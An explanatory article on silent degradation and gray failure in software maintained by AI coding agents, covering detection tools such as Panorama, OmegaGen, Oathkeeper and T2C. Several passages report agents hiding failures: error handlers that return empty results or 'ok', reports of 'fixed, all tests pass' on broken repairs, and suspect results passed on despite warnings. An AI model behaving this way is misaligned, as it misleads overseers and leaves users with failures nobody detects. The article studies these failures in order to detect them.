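# Detecting silent degradation in systems built and maintained by AI agents

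## How software is judged healthy, and what changes when agents maintain it

Silent degradation is a lasting or growing loss of function in software whose own indicators stay good. For example, a backup program might write empty files every night and record each run as complete. Engineers faced this problem long before AI, but it has become more pressing because AI agents now write a large share of new software, and often its tests and monitoring too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, edits files and runs commands with little supervision. In an agent-maintained system, agents make most of the changes to the code, the configuration or the daily operation, while people set goals and check results. The overseer, the person or body responsible for the system, usually does not read every change.

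### What the usual checks observe

Most software runs on servers, out of sight, so the people responsible for it rely on observers, which are components or people that judge whether the system is healthy. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping services running, distinguishes white-box monitoring, which uses data from inside the system, from black-box monitoring, which tests behaviour from outside as a user would see it. Google's teams make heavy use of white-box monitoring and modest use of black-box monitoring.

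The simplest health check is the heartbeat, a short signal that a program sends at fixed intervals. When the signal stops, the operator concludes that the program has died. While it continues, the operator knows only that the program can still run the few lines of code that send it, and has to assume that the rest of the program works.

A health check is an automatic query to find out whether a component is working. The component returns a simple answer, typically "OK", which covers only what whoever wrote the code behind it thought to include. A minimal check returns "OK" whenever the program can reply at all, while a more careful one first opens a connection to the database.

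Tests mostly run before a change goes live. A unit test feeds a chosen input to one small part of the program and compares the output with the expected one. It is good at catching changes that break behaviour that used to work, known as regressions, provided someone wrote a test for that behaviour. To keep unit tests fast and repeatable, developers replace outside systems such as databases with mocks, which are stand-ins that return scripted replies. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, point out that a passing test is informative only if the mock matches the real system, and that it can stop matching as the real code changes.

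An end-to-end test runs the whole path from a customer's click to the final result. It comes much closer to checking what users care about, but it usually runs in a test environment, so the developer has to assume that the live system behaves the same way and will continue to. An end-to-end probe removes part of that assumption by periodically sending an artificial request through the live system and checking the result.

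Logs are lines of text that a program writes as it runs. They contain the events that a programmer chose to record, and they help only if someone reads them and can tell a bad line from a normal one. Metrics are numbers collected over time. Google's chapter recommends four for any service with users: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). The error count can miss silent degradation because a web server can return a success code with the wrong content. According to the chapter, only end-to-end tests can detect this.

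Finally, an alert is a rule that turns a metric or a log line into a message to a person. Whoever writes the rule must foresee the symptom and pick a threshold. The recipient must also pay attention, and Google's engineers found that people who receive too many urgent alerts begin to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. Teams therefore limit the number of alerts, which leaves faint or ambiguous symptoms uncovered.

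### The orders that never reach the warehouse

Take a small online shop. Every ten minutes a job (a program that starts, does one piece of work and exits) fetches new orders from the shop's database and sends them to the warehouse. An agent maintains the job. Now and then the database is slow, the fetch fails and the job crashes, so the overseer asks the agent to stop the crashes. The agent writes this:

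```
def fetch_orders():
    try:
        return database.new_orders()
    except Exception:
        return []
```

The changed code tries to fetch the new orders and returns an empty list if anything goes wrong. The crashes stop, and at first the change does little harm because the next run picks up whatever the failed one missed. But an empty list is also the correct result on a night with no new orders, so the rest of the program cannot distinguish that from a failed fetch. Some weeks later a colleague changes the database password. Every fetch now fails, the job finds nothing to send, and no order reaches the warehouse.

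| Observer | What it reports | What its reader has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The job starts every ten minutes | A job that starts also does its work |
| Health check | "OK": the last run exited normally | A normal exit means a successful run |
| Unit tests | All pass, on stand-in orders | The real database replies as the stand-in does |
| End-to-end test | Passed before release, on a test database | The live database still accepts the job's password |
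| Log | "0 orders to send", run after run | Zero is a plausible number |
| Metrics | No errors, short run times | A failure would count as an error |
| Alerts | None | Someone wrote a rule for this symptom |
| Warehouse staff | No new orders | The shop has sold nothing |
| Customers | No parcel | |

Every entry in the middle column is accurate. The shop's sales page shows orders coming in and the warehouse's screen shows none, so anyone who compared the two would find the fault in a minute, but nobody has that task. Engineers call this a gray failure, meaning that a user experiences a failure while the system's own observer reports that it is healthy. They call the disagreement between observers differential observability. Time to detection runs from the start of a fault until someone who can act knows of it. Here, that is however long it takes for a customer to lose patience and the complaint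 to reach the overseer.

An obvious fix, raising an alert when the number of orders sent falls to zero, still requires a judgement about what is normal for the shop. The alert would work at noon but produce false alarms at four in the morning.

The example also shows how silent degradation differs from related problems. The agent started with a crash, which the operating system recorded and the overseer heard about. The repair replaced the crash with a silent failure, one that breaks the system's purpose without an error signal reaching anyone who can act. Because the loss then lasts, it is also silent degradation. In an outage, the service is unavailable and its users generally notice at once, whereas this shop's website works perfectly. A security breach involves an intruder, who may leave every function intact and can adapt to the detector; the warehouse job has no adversary. The AI model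 has not become worse either. A decline in the model behind an agent can make its later changes worse, but the code in the example would fail in the same way even if the model had improved every week since writing it.

### What agents change

Human programmers have written code that swallows errors, as those five lines do, for decades. The case for treating agent-maintained systems separately therefore rests on differences of degree, some better documented than others.

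The best-documented change is in volume. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it takes effect. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests there began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million, roughly six times the March number. The share can be higher inside a large company. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). These figures don't measure the quality of the code. They also don't show how many systems agents maintain, since a person may review an agent's draft closely and maintain the code from then on.

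Whether people do read it is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision, so review became the bottleneck. This is partly reassuring, because reviewers were still finding things to object to. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) is bleaker, quoting an Amazon engineer who said that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one anonymous account, while the study covers hundreds of firms, but an average across firms can hide teams that have stopped reviewing carefully. In any case, the warehouse handler is the sort of change that gets through a hurried review, because it is short, looks prudent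 and does stop the crashes.

A single agent now often writes the code, tests and monitors. If three people had written them, the tester might have asked what happens when the fetch fails, or the person writing the health check might have asked what a successful run looks like. An agent that believes an empty list means "no orders" can write that belief into the function, the mock and the health check. All three will then agree even when the list is empty because the fetch failed, so their agreement is not evidence that the system works.

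*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests that five coding agents made to real repositories. Half of those that changed program code included no change to any test. Error handling was tested least. Among accepted changes, 81% of the new Python lines in error-handling blocks like the one in the warehouse job were not run by any test. The figure for Java was 86%, but from only 43 lines. The study measured no human pull requests, so it cannot show whether people test such lines more. Hora and Robbes (2025) found that 36% of agents' commits (saved sets of changes) that touched tests added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits that did. Agents also seldom recheck their own work unprompted. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend their own code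 step by step without outside feedback. In 94.9% of the steps that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error.

Agents may also tend to write code that keeps running when it should stop. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a function that tries to save a record, catches the failure, logs a warning and still returns the status "ok". Parris attributes this tendency to training that rewards output human raters like, since raters punish a crash more than a quietly wrong result. He ran an automatic scanner over 955 files attributed to AI and 955 comparable files by people. It flagged 263 failures of exception handling (the code that deals with errors) in the AI files, about 1.4 times the 185 it flagged in the human ones.

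This evidence is only suggestive, because Parris built the scanner he was testing, the comparison is observational, and the human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks. Counting patterns in files also doesn't test the proposed cause. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings, which Parris lists as future work.

Finally, the overseer often relies mainly on the agent's own reports. In the warehouse case, the agent might report "Fixed the timeout crash; all tests pass", and both statements would be true. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested how often finished repairs were correct. Four models each attempted 50 software repairs five times. GPT-5 submitted a repair in all 250 runs, but only 44% of those repairs passed the project's tests. Newer models solve more such tasks, so the size of the gap is out of date. The gap still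 matters because, as Mehta notes, a live system rarely has a trustworthy test for each fix, so operators watch whether the agent finished.

Asking the same model again is of limited help because its failures tend to repeat on the same tasks. GPT-5 failed all five attempts on 19 of the 50 tasks. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks at the same overall rate, it would have failed all five attempts on about three. Part of the excess is because some tasks are harder than others, but an overseer still can't assume that five matching answers are right.

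How much damage this does in practice is hard to say, and the most striking figures are the least reliable. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders in which 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. The company behind the survey, Undo, sells debugging tools. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "linked", and the 81% is reported without a comparable figure for code written by people.

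The role of AI in incidents is disputed even within one firm. Nolan reports that internal Amazon documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, that this reference later disappeared, and that Amazon says only one incident involved AI and AI did not cause it. Surveys also miss incidents that nobody has noticed, so the shop in the example would have reported none on the day after the password change.

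## Azure's gray failures and the gap between two observers

The online shop is an invented example, but Microsoft engineers have traced similar failures in Azure, the company's cloud service, which rents computers and storage to customers. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) used these incidents to define the term precisely in *Gray Failure*. They wrote that gray failure was behind most of the cloud incidents they had dealt with, but they published no count.

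Engineers who build reliable services usually install spare components, watch for a component that stops, and move its work to a spare. This relies on the fail-stop assumption, which is that a component either works correctly or stops altogether. In the Azure incidents, components kept running but worked badly.

### Four kinds of incident

In a data centre, switches pass packets of data between servers. Several core switches offer parallel routes, so when one crashes, packets travel through the others. But a switch can also keep running while silently dropping some packets at random. Routing protocols typically keep using such a switch, which causes delays and odd errors in applications.

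Azure also rents out virtual machines, software-simulated computers that share a physical one. A program called the compute manager judged their health by their heartbeats. Each virtual machine sent its heartbeats by a local call to a helper program on the same physical computer, which forwarded them to the manager. The heartbeats therefore kept arriving when a driver bug cut a virtual machine off from the network, and the manager took no action until a customer complained. In one incident, a virtual machine's network traffic dropped soon after Azure moved it to another physical computer, but the manager recorded it as unhealthy only when the user rebooted it.

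The third case began with a storage server that was almost full. Huang and colleagues went through it step by step in their conference talk:

1. A bug in the reporting of free space hid the problem from the storage manager, the program that assigns data to servers.
2. The manager kept sending new data to the server, which crashed.
3. The server rebooted, looked healthy again, received more data and crashed again.
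4. After several rounds, a failure detector classed the server as broken and removed it.
5. The system copied the lost server's data onto the remaining ones, which filled them up too. They began to crash in the same way, until the failure cascaded through the service.

Each automatic repair was a reasonable response to a crash, but a reboot does not create disk space, and removing a server destroys some.

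In the last kind of incident, a virtual machine crashes because it loses its disk. The disk sits in a separate storage cluster, which the machine reaches over the network, so a failure in either the storage or the network can cause the crash. The detector on the computing side may then attribute the crash to the computing side, because that is where it happened. Huang and colleagues had seen teams blame each other for such incidents because none of them had clear evidence of the cause.

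### Why more switches can make things worse

Adding core switches protects a network against crashes but can make it more vulnerable to gray failures. This is because, in services such as search engines, a front-end server splits a request into m smaller ones, sends them to m back-end servers and waits for almost all the replies.

Suppose there are n core switches and each small request crosses one of them, chosen at random. It avoids one particular switch with probability (n − 1)/n. If the choices are independent, all m avoid that switch with probability ((n − 1)/n)^m. The original request therefore meets the switch with probability

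1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m.

If a request splits into 64 small requests, each sent randomly through one of 16 switches, the chance that all of them miss a given switch is (15/16)^64, or about 0.016. The request therefore passes through that switch about 98% of the time, compared with about 6% for a request that makes a single trip.

Adding switches also raises the chance that at least one is failing. If each has a probability p of dropping packets at a given moment, the probability that at least one of n is doing so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, that is about 4% with four switches and 15% with sixteen. A request that makes a single trip still has a 1% chance of crossing a bad switch, but a request that fans out crosses nearly every switch, so its risk rises almost as fast as the number of switches.

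Huang and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that a gray failure at any core switch will delay nearly every front-end request. The formula gives the chance that a request crosses the switch, but a bad switch may still deliver most packets. If it drops 2% of them and each small request is a single packet, only about 8% of the fanned-out requests lose anything. Real requests often contain many packets, which raises that figure.

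Demirbas (2019), in *Paper review. Gray Failure*, objects that this isn't a problem with redundancy. Redundancy means that a request succeeds if any one of several parts works, whereas the search engine's request needs all of them to work. This seems logically right, but the same sixteen switches are spares for a small website on the same network. Whether the network is healthy therefore depends partly on who is using it, and the definition of gray failure builds on that.

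### Two verdicts on one system

In the model, a system provides a service to an app, which may be a program, a person or another system. Inside the system are an observer, which assesses whether the system is healthy, and a reactor, which acts on that assessment, for example by rebooting a server. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy.

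| | The app finds the system healthy | The app finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer finds it healthy** | Normal operation, or a minor latent fault | Gray failure |
| **The observer finds it unhealthy** | A fault caught early, or a false alarm | An ordinary failure, such as a crash |

Both cells where the verdicts differ are cases of differential observability, but only gray failure is harmful. In a gray failure, users suffer but the observer detects no problem, so the reactor does nothing. When only the observer detects a problem, the reactor can repair it before users suffer.

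Systems often move through the table over time. A memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it, starts as a latent fault that nobody notices. As memory runs short, some users see slow responses while the observer still reports good health. The observer agrees with the users only when the program crashes, and by then the failure is complete. In the storage incident, the observer's verdict matched the users' after each crash and differed again after each reboot. The virtual machines were recording more disk errors before the storage service detected anything wrong, so there was time to act.

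An observer can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate data. The AWS guide *Gray failures* gives an example with three applications that share a system. Their average response times are 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds, and an alarm sounds when the overall average passes 60. If the first application slows to 70 milliseconds, it is 40% slower and its requests may be timing out, but the alarm does not sound because the overall average is still just under 60.

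Demirbas has a simpler explanation. If engineers had specified the healthy behaviour they wanted, they would have seen that their detectors did not check for it. On this view, they should have specified what the virtual machine needed from its disk and included a check for it. But a complete specification of a large system is very hard to write, and some behaviour, such as losing 2% of packets, is acceptable to one user and ruinous to another. Engineers can compare the two observers' verdicts before they have a specification, though this has a drawback when no user reaches a verdict.

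### Narrowing the gap

Huang and colleagues call a gray failure extrinsic when the observer monitors poorly and a better one would eliminate the failure. The virtual machine's heartbeat is close to this kind. In an intrinsic gray failure, each component has only partial information, so none can detect the fault alone. Random packet loss is often intrinsic, since a server can detect that packets were lost but not which switch dropped them.

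The obvious remedy for extrinsic cases is to collect more signals than a heartbeat. The network counters inside the virtual machine would have shown early on that it was isolated. But Azure can't always look inside its customers' machines, so a second remedy is to approximate what users see, for example by sending test messages between servers and timing them. These probes add load to a system that may already be degraded.

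Intrinsic cases need observations from many places. Azure's *Deepview* combines data on disk failures from across the cloud with a map of how servers, switches and storage connect, then estimates which component best explains the pattern. It cut the number of unexplained disk failures from tens of thousands to several hundred and brought detection time under ten minutes. It also gives the disagreeing teams some evidence.

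The last remedy is to look for patterns over time. *Gray Failure* (Huang and Li, 2024), a talk with the same title as the original paper, describes how Azure does this for memory leaks. A single server's memory use varies too much with what customers are running to be judged on its own. A system called RESIN therefore groups servers by how much memory a given program uses on them, say 50 to 100 megabytes, and tracks how many servers fall in each group. It raises an alert when a group's count rises more than three standard deviations above its usual mean. Microsoft credits RESIN with a 41-fold reduction in reboots due to low memory and a tenfold reduction in failed requests for new virtual machines.

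### Callers as observers

Demirbas also advises never masking a fault silently. A program that works around an error should report it as well. Much existing software doesn't, and rewriting it by hand would take a long time. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presents Panorama, a tool that adds this reporting automatically.

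One of their examples comes from ZooKeeper, a program that helps coordinate the servers of a larger service. One ZooKeeper server acts as leader and the others follow it. In one incident, the leader kept exchanging heartbeats with its followers while clients could not write any data. The problem was visible to other programs, because requests to the leader timed out and followers that asked it for a copy of its data got errors. But the followers' code only wrote to a log and closed the connection.

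Panorama reads a program's source code, finds where one component calls another, and adds reporting to the code that handles errors from those calls. Each report records which component detected the problem, which component it concerns and what the caller was doing at the time. Successful calls produce favourable reports. Panorama shares the reports between machines and takes a majority vote among observers, so one faulty caller can't cause a healthy component to be marked unhealthy.

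An early version missed a ZooKeeper failure in which a corrupted packet had killed the thread (a strand of work within a program) that processed requests. Another thread was still handing requests over, apparently with success, because it was only placing them in a queue with room for about two billion. The revised version treats such a handover as pending until it finds evidence that the work was completed, and counts a request that stays pending too long against the component.

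To test Panorama, its developers reproduced 15 gray failures that had occurred in four widely used systems. Panorama detected each one within 7 seconds. The systems' built-in detectors and two more advanced ones caught only one of them within five minutes, which took 86 seconds. Panorama added less than 3% to response times. In a 25-hour run without injected faults, 705 of 797,219 verdicts were unfavourable, all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up.

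Panorama's majority vote can fail when many observers are wrong for the same reason. When the researchers overloaded many of the followers at once, their reports outnumbered the rest, and Panorama reported a healthy leader as unhealthy.

### Watchdogs from the program's own code

Callers can report only the problems they encounter. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied 100 failures in which a program kept running but lost some of its functions. In 48 of them, a function was stuck. Many affected internal tasks, such as cleaning up stored data, where a caller may not notice a failure for a long time. Engineers took a median of six days and five hours to diagnose the cause.

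Specific conditions, such as unusual input, a flaky disk or a fault in another process, triggered 71 of the 100 failures, so ordinary tests before release would probably have missed many of them. Better tests can catch some of these failures. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024) reports that Legolas, a later tool that injects faults during testing, found 20 new partial failure bugs in six well-tested systems.

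Lou and colleagues instead built OmegaGen, which generates a watchdog, a checker that runs alongside the live program. It works roughly as follows:

1. It finds the parts of the program that run continuously, such as the loop that saves data to disk.
2. Within them it keeps the operations that depend on their surroundings, such as writing a file or waiting for a lock. It discards arithmetic and sorting, which tests can cover.
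3. It packages these operations as small checkers and adds hooks to the main program that supply them with its current data.
4. The watchdog runs the checkers regularly inside the same process, on copies of the data and with test files in place of the real ones.
5. If an operation raises an error, takes more than four seconds or becomes much slower than usual, the watchdog reports the operation.

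If the program's disk hangs, the watchdog's write to the same disk should hang too. In one failure of the Cassandra database, the watchdog hit a bad disk almost four seconds before the main program did.

The researchers reproduced 22 real failures in six systems. OmegaGen's watchdogs detected 20, with a median time of 4.2 seconds, and identified the exact faulty instruction in 11 cases. The best of four hand-written alternatives detected 11. Checks modelled on Panorama detected 7, whereas Panorama detected all 15 failures in its own evaluation. I don't think these results contradict each other, because each team chose its own set of failures and OmegaGen's included many that clients could not see. The two methods complement each other. In one of the two cases that OmegaGen missed, a manager kept assigning work to a machine whose network address it could not look up. The Panorama-style check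 caught this in about seven seconds, because the program waiting for the work was an outside observer.

OmegaGen has higher overhead, reducing operations per second by 5.0% to 6.6%. Under heavy load, up to about 1% of its checks raised false alarms, but a second check before each alert removed nearly all of them.

A watchdog is also weak at catching silently wrong results, which made up 15 of the 100 failures in the study. It can detect that a write failed, but not that the program wrote the wrong data. Detecting wrong data requires a semantic checker, which is code that tests whether the running system meets a specific guarantee.

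### Where the definition strains

In the warehouse example, some time passes between the first failed fetch and the first customer who notices a missing parcel. During that time the observer reports good health and no user has seen a problem, so the shop falls in the same cell of the model as a healthy system. Huang and colleagues describe this cell as "no failure at all", though they allow that it can contain minor latent faults. But a shop that has stopped shipping has a serious fault, and a backup program that writes empty files could stay in that cell for years, until someone needs a backup.

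It seems better to treat silent degradation as the wider category and gray failure as the part of it that some user has already noticed. Gray failure could instead be defined by what a user would observe if they checked, but somebody would then have to say what to check for, which brings back the specification that Demirbas wanted.

A different problem arises when the only user is another program. The model allows an app to be a program, but that program has to be able to recognise a failure, and the job that receives an empty list of orders can't. An AI agent can judge whether an answer looks plausible, but it can still pass on a wrong one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on services that returned wrong results without any error. Unguarded agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Warnings barely helped: when a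 monitor attached one to a suspect result, the agents still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of runs.

An agent can therefore have evidence of a failure and still pass the result on. This may be partly because agents habitually supply a number, since a short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The problem gets worse when the intermediate program rewrites an error as plausible text, because the person reading the output then sees nothing odd. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an assistant in which this happened.

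The definition of gray failure still applies when the same agent created both the fault and the observer. If an agent writes a faulty function and a health check that passes it, and a customer doesn't receive a parcel, that is a gray failure. The remedy of adding observers is less effective in this case, because it helps only if the observers can be wrong in different ways.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write programs for short tasks, kept faulty programs whose faults were fairly hard to expose, and had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 2.98% of the tests models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug, and that many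 tests treated the buggy behaviour as correct.

These were small exercises, and Konstantinou and colleagues mostly used smaller or older models, so the exact rates may not carry over to current agents. Still, the same models did better when they had not seen the code, which suggests that writing the tests first is enough to gain some independence. Even then, they missed three quarters of the faults. A later review by an agent is not a safe substitute, because *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that coding agents asked to review work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work.

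### What weakens when agents maintain the system

Panorama needs errors to reach the boundary between components. It could handle the warehouse job as written, because it could place its report inside the error handler, before the line that returns the empty list. The report would wrongly attribute the fault to the database, but it would still lead someone to the right place. It would be harder for Panorama to catch the function Parris describes, which fails to save a record and still returns "ok". Components that call the function see a success, so Panorama would collect favourable reports about it. As agents write more code like this, callers see fewer failures they can report.

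Tao, Zhang and colleagues tested how visible failures are in software that agents write (*Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, 2026). They had agents generate 200 systems of small cooperating programs. Once a system was running and had passed its health check, they injected 13 types of fault, such as killing the database or shifting the clock. They then searched the logs for a message that pointed to the fault and found one for 4.95% to 13.99% of the faults, depending on the model. The logs were often long, but they recorded ordinary requests and status codes.

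That figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. It counts systems that never ran as showing no signal, and leaving those out raises the best result to 20.62%. Some faults may also have done little harm, and there was no comparison with systems written by people. But even killing the database, which is not a subtle fault, left a clear message in only 7.62% of cases. Giving the agents written guidance on logging raised GPT-5.5's result from 4.95% to 13.62%, but Claude Opus 4.8's only from 6.32% to 7.31%.

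Majority votes are also weaker evidence in systems built by agents. Panorama's developers assumed that components trust one another and that different teams may have written them. If one agent wrote all the callers, ten favourable reports may be little better evidence than one. As with the overloaded followers, the reports can share an error, but here the error hides a real fault instead of suggesting a false one.

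OmegaGen instead relies on the program itself to determine what needs checking. This helps when agents change code quickly, because OmegaGen can regenerate the watchdogs in under five minutes for most of the systems in the study. But if an agent deletes the step that sends orders to the warehouse, the next watchdog will have no checker for that step and will correctly report that everything still in the program works.

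## Silent rule violations in ZooKeeper and similar systems, and the checkers that catch them

Semantic checkers can catch violations of a system's guarantees that OmegaGen's watchdogs miss, such as a message that arrives twice when it should arrive once. Writing these checkers by hand takes expert knowledge and a lot of time. One version of HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many servers, had 6,306 public methods, and a single method can have several guarantees. Researchers have therefore tried to derive checkers from tests, which most projects already have.

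### A record that outlived its session

ZooKeeper, the coordination program in which Panorama found a stuck leader, stores small records for other programs. Some of these records are temporary. ZooKeeper guarantees that it will keep a temporary record until the session of the client that created it ends, and then delete it. Other programs use these records to track which of their members are alive.

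*Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) describes a case in which ZooKeeper violated this guarantee. A program that read messages from Kafka, a messaging system, had registered itself with a temporary record, and the record remained after the program crashed. Kafka clients that looked up the list of readers found the crashed program and kept trying to connect to it. ZooKeeper kept running and reported no error.

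The cause was a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in a certain order. To close a session, ZooKeeper first deleted the session's temporary records and then removed the session. If a request to create another temporary record arrived between these two steps, ZooKeeper accepted it because the session still existed. It then removed the session but left the new record in place, with no later step to delete it.

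ZooKeeper's developers already had a test of this promise, and it passed. In simplified form, it reads:

```
client = connect(timeout)
client.create("/stest", temporary=True)
client.disconnect()
other = connect(timeout)
assert other.exists("/stest")
sleep(2 * timeout)
assert not other.exists("/stest")
```

The test creates one record with a fixed name, "/stest", disconnects, checks that the record is still there, waits for the session to expire, and checks that the record is gone. It runs in a controlled setup where no other request arrives while the session is closing, so the race never occurs. Running it against the live system probably would not have helped either, because the bug affected only some records and "/stest" was not one of them.

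The developers fixed the race, but other bugs broke the promise again. Apache, the foundation behind ZooKeeper, publishes the project's bug reports. In one from June 2012, *ZOOKEEPER 1496*, a tester found a lock record almost three hours old whose client had exited. This was a different race between closing a session and creating a record. Later failures had other causes. In one, a follower server failed while reading a message, and the error-handling code did not reset a counter. In another, someone changed a server's clock, and a six-year-old bug made ZooKeeper miscalculate when sessions expire. The user who filed Apache's *ZOOKEEPER 4678* could still produce leftover records by cutting the network between two servers, in two versions that were supposed to contain an earlier fix.

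A test for each of these bugs would guard against that bug coming back. None of them would guard the promise itself.

### What 109 failures had in common

To find out how common such failures are, Lou, Jing and Huang sampled bug reports from nine widely used systems, including ZooKeeper, Kafka, HDFS and the databases Cassandra and MongoDB. They identified 747 reports of likely production failures. In 268 of these, or 36%, the system had violated one of its guarantees without a crash or a clear error. They report the average across the nine systems, which is 39%. The true share is probably higher, because a bug tracker contains only failures that somebody noticed.

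They then studied 109 of the silent failures in depth. Of the broken promises, 68% dated from the system's first stable release, and 87% appeared explicitly in the documentation or settings. In 73% of cases, an existing test covered the broken promise but, as in ZooKeeper, ran under conditions that didn't trigger the failure. For more than half of the failures, the test suite contained similar triggering conditions, but only in tests of other features. Developers would have exposed one HDFS failure by copying a single line, which sets up an encrypted folder, from one test into another.

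In 40% of cases, the system followed a rule at first and violated it later. For example, HDFS initially placed the copies of a data block according to its rules, but after some servers failed, all the copies ended up on the same rack. A single check when the data is written would miss this, so a checker has to keep running. A checker inside one component could have detected 74% of the violations without information from other machines.

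In all 34 cases where users explained how they had discovered the problem, they had noticed something odd elsewhere, such as an error in another request or a strange log entry. One Cassandra user wrote that they were "quite lucky" to have found deletion markers in data that nobody had deleted, in time to stop a migration.

MongoDB had the lowest share of silent failures, at 20%. Its developers leave many internal checks switched on in production, which turns some silent violations into crashes. This is only weak evidence that the checks help, since the nine systems differ in many other ways. A drawback of the policy is that some users began to see occasional crashes after upgrading.

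### Oathkeeper: rules from past failures

When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that reproduces it. Lou, Jing and Huang built Oathkeeper to work out from that test which promise the bug had broken:

1. Oathkeeper runs the test on the repaired version and on the buggy version, and records the order of operations and changes of state in each run.
2. From the repaired run, it infers rules that fit one of 18 templates, such as "every A is followed by a B".
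3. It keeps only the rules that the buggy run breaks.
4. It runs the project's other tests on the repaired version and discards any rule that they break.
5. It checks the remaining rules against the live system every second.

Suppose the repaired run produces the events A, B, C, A, B and the buggy run produces A, B, C, A. The repaired run fits three rules, which are that every A is followed by a B, every C by an A, and every C by a B. The buggy run also has an A after its C, so the second rule is unrelated to the bug and Oathkeeper drops it. It keeps the other two for now. The third rule may be a coincidence. If so, another test may produce a C with no B after it, and step 4 will then remove the rule.

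Oathkeeper derived 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and Kafka. The researchers then reproduced seven failures that appeared 9 to 34 months after the old ones and had different causes. Oathkeeper detected six of them, in 0.91 seconds on average. One of the six was the leftover lock record of 2012, which it caught with rules learned from the first ZooKeeper race. Oathkeeper reduced throughput by an average of 1.27%, and between 4% and 12% of the activated rules raised false alarms.

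The test favoured Oathkeeper because the researchers chose newer failures that violated rules related to those violated in older failures. Oathkeeper does little to catch violations of a rule that nobody has yet seen broken.

### T2C: checkers from ordinary tests

In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) derived checkers from a system's tests, so they didn't need a past failure to work from. They first examined 210 tests from six systems to see what a tool could extract. Of these, 183 contained an assertion, a line stating what must be true at that point in the test. About 65% of those 183 had checking logic that would also make sense in production. Many of the others compared a result with a number or piece of text that only someone who knew the system could explain.

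Their tool, T2C, turns a test into a checker in five steps. For the last line of the ZooKeeper test, they work like this:

1. T2C finds the assertion that "/stest" no longer exists and collects the lines needed to evaluate it. It leaves out operations that change the system, such as creating a record, because a checker should only observe.
2. It replaces fixed values with parameters, so that "/stest" becomes any record p. If a value appears in several places, T2C uses the same parameter in all of them.
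3. It derives the precondition, which is the sequence of events after which the assertion should hold. To find it, T2C runs the test and records the operations on the server: a session opens, it creates temporary record p, and it closes. The test's fixed waiting time is no longer needed, because the checker can wait for the session to close. T2C also tries variants of the sequence with a step repeated, removed, added or swapped, since live traffic rarely matches a test exactly.
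4. It validates the checker. The checker must compile and run, pass when it replaces the assertion in its own test, and raise no alarm while other passing tests run.
5. Developers deploy the checkers they want alongside the system. When live events match a precondition, T2C runs the checker with the actual values and alerts the operators if it fails.

The result is a rule that once a session closes, any temporary record it created must be gone. The rule applies to any record name and doesn't depend on which bug left the record behind.

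Lou, Parikesit and colleagues applied T2C to ZooKeeper, HDFS and the databases Cassandra and HBase. The four systems have about 12,300 tests. T2C targeted 2,172 that check the behaviour of the whole system, and turned 672 of them into validated checkers. The researchers then reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported, and made sure no checker came from a test that could reproduce any of these failures. T2C detected 15 of the 20, including the original ZooKeeper race, with a median detection time of 0.188 seconds.

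They compared T2C with three alternatives on the same failures. The table gives false alarms as a share of all checks in runs without a real failure, and its last two columns are averages over the four systems.

| Method | Failures caught, of 20 | False alarms | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests, rerun against the live system | 1 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| Inferred relations between stored values | 3 | 12.0% | 59.7% |
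| Oathkeeper's rules | 5 | 10.2% | 1.8% |
| T2C | 15 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Rerunning the tests unchanged caught almost nothing (first row), so much depends on replacing their fixed values. The comparison may be unfair to Oathkeeper. It caught five of the 11 failures in ZooKeeper and HDFS, the systems its developers built it for, but none of the nine in Cassandra and HBase, which T2C's team adapted it to.

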